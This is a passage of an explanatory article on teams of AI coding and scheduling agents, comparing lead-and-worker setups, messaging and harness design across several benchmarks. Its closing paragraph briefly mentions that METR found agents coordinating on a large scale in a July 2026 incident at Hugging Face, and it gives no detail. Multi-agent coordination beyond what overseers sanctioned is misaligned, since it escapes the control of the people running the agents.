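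A lead agent divides the task among workers that share its workspace and combines what they produce. The models were three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna, from strongest to weakest), all at medium reasoning effort.

Teams did better than single agents here. A single Sol agent scored 0.577, and a team of Sol agents with the same guidance scored 0.632. But teams cost three to seven times as much, and Samway and colleagues did not give single agents and teams equal budgets. A single agent given a team's budget for more attempts might close some of the gap.

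Samway and colleagues then let agents message one another while they worked. The scores of Sol and Terra teams did not change by more than noise, but Luna teams lost between 4.4 and 7.1 points. Stronger models wrote more. With minimal guidance, all three models sent seven to nine messages per task, but Sol's messages contained 3.4 times as much text as Luna's.

In both conditions, the lead sent each worker an assignment and received its final report. The extra messages mostly went from workers to the lead, and Samway and colleagues describe them as mainly status reports about work whose outcome the lead would receive anyway. Workers sent one another less than one message per task, even when instructed to collaborate. The result therefore shows that extra updates were of little use to a team that already exchanged assignments and final reports, but it does not show that such a team could do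 without communication.

The timing of the lead's own work mattered more. With minimal guidance, a Sol lead scored 0.618 when it waited for its workers and 0.559 when it kept working alongside them. In the records that Samway and colleagues read, leads that kept working often acted on partial results or finished the task before their workers did. More detailed guidance, which included an instruction to collect every report first, closed the gap.

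### When the result is a calendar

In office work, agents have to produce calendars that agree, much as agents writing software have to produce merged code. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (September 2026) reports that agents arranging meetings got into loops of acknowledgements, negotiated endlessly and made split bookings.

The loops are a problem of common ground, because each confirmation may itself need confirming. A calendar entry that both agents can read could end the exchange, much as the shared folder let coding agents see each other's work.

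When agents schedule a meeting, an evaluator also has to compare all the calendars. Suppose two agents agree on Tuesday afternoon, but one enters 2 p.m. and the other enters 3 p.m. The conversation ends in agreement and each calendar contains a valid meeting, but the agents' users will arrive an hour apart.

### Harness, model and task

Much of the difference between these results comes from the harness. With the same coding agent and the same 50 tasks, GPT-5.5 pairs passed from 26% to 70%, depending mainly on whether they could share code and had a lead to combine it.

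When the harness allowed only messages, pairs of agents still did worse than single agents, even with a newer model. GPT-5.5 pairs passed 46% fewer tasks than a single GPT-5.5 agent, and GPT-5 pairs had passed 42% fewer. This comparison is rough because the GPT-5.5 experiment used fewer tasks, a different coding agent and different merging rules.

Model strength affects whether a team is worth using. On ProgramBench, teams of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored no better than a single Haiku agent and cost about twice as much. With minimal guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 teams also did no better than a single Opus agent, but because the lead agent almost never delegated. With detailed guidance, the Opus teams scored 0.043 to 0.063 higher than a single Opus agent given the same guidance.

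A weak model can also help with one part of a task and hurt another. A lead can ignore a poor suggestion from a worker more easily than it can repair poor code. When a Sol lead used Luna workers to explore the program and plan, the team scored about 0.60, compared with 0.577 for Sol alone. When the Luna workers wrote the code, the score fell to about 0.56.

The best use of workers also depended on the task. On ProgramBench, a team that delegated only the planning did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost, because several workers could explore the program at once. On Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 tasks where agents start with an outline of the code, delegating the writing worked best. CooperBench's features are short and deliberately overlap, which leaves less room for either benefit.

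METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found agents coordinating on a much larger scale than in these tests when it investigated the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The low scores of CooperBench's pairs are therefore evidence about two agents with private copies and a message channel, and don't set a limit on what agents can do together under other conditions.
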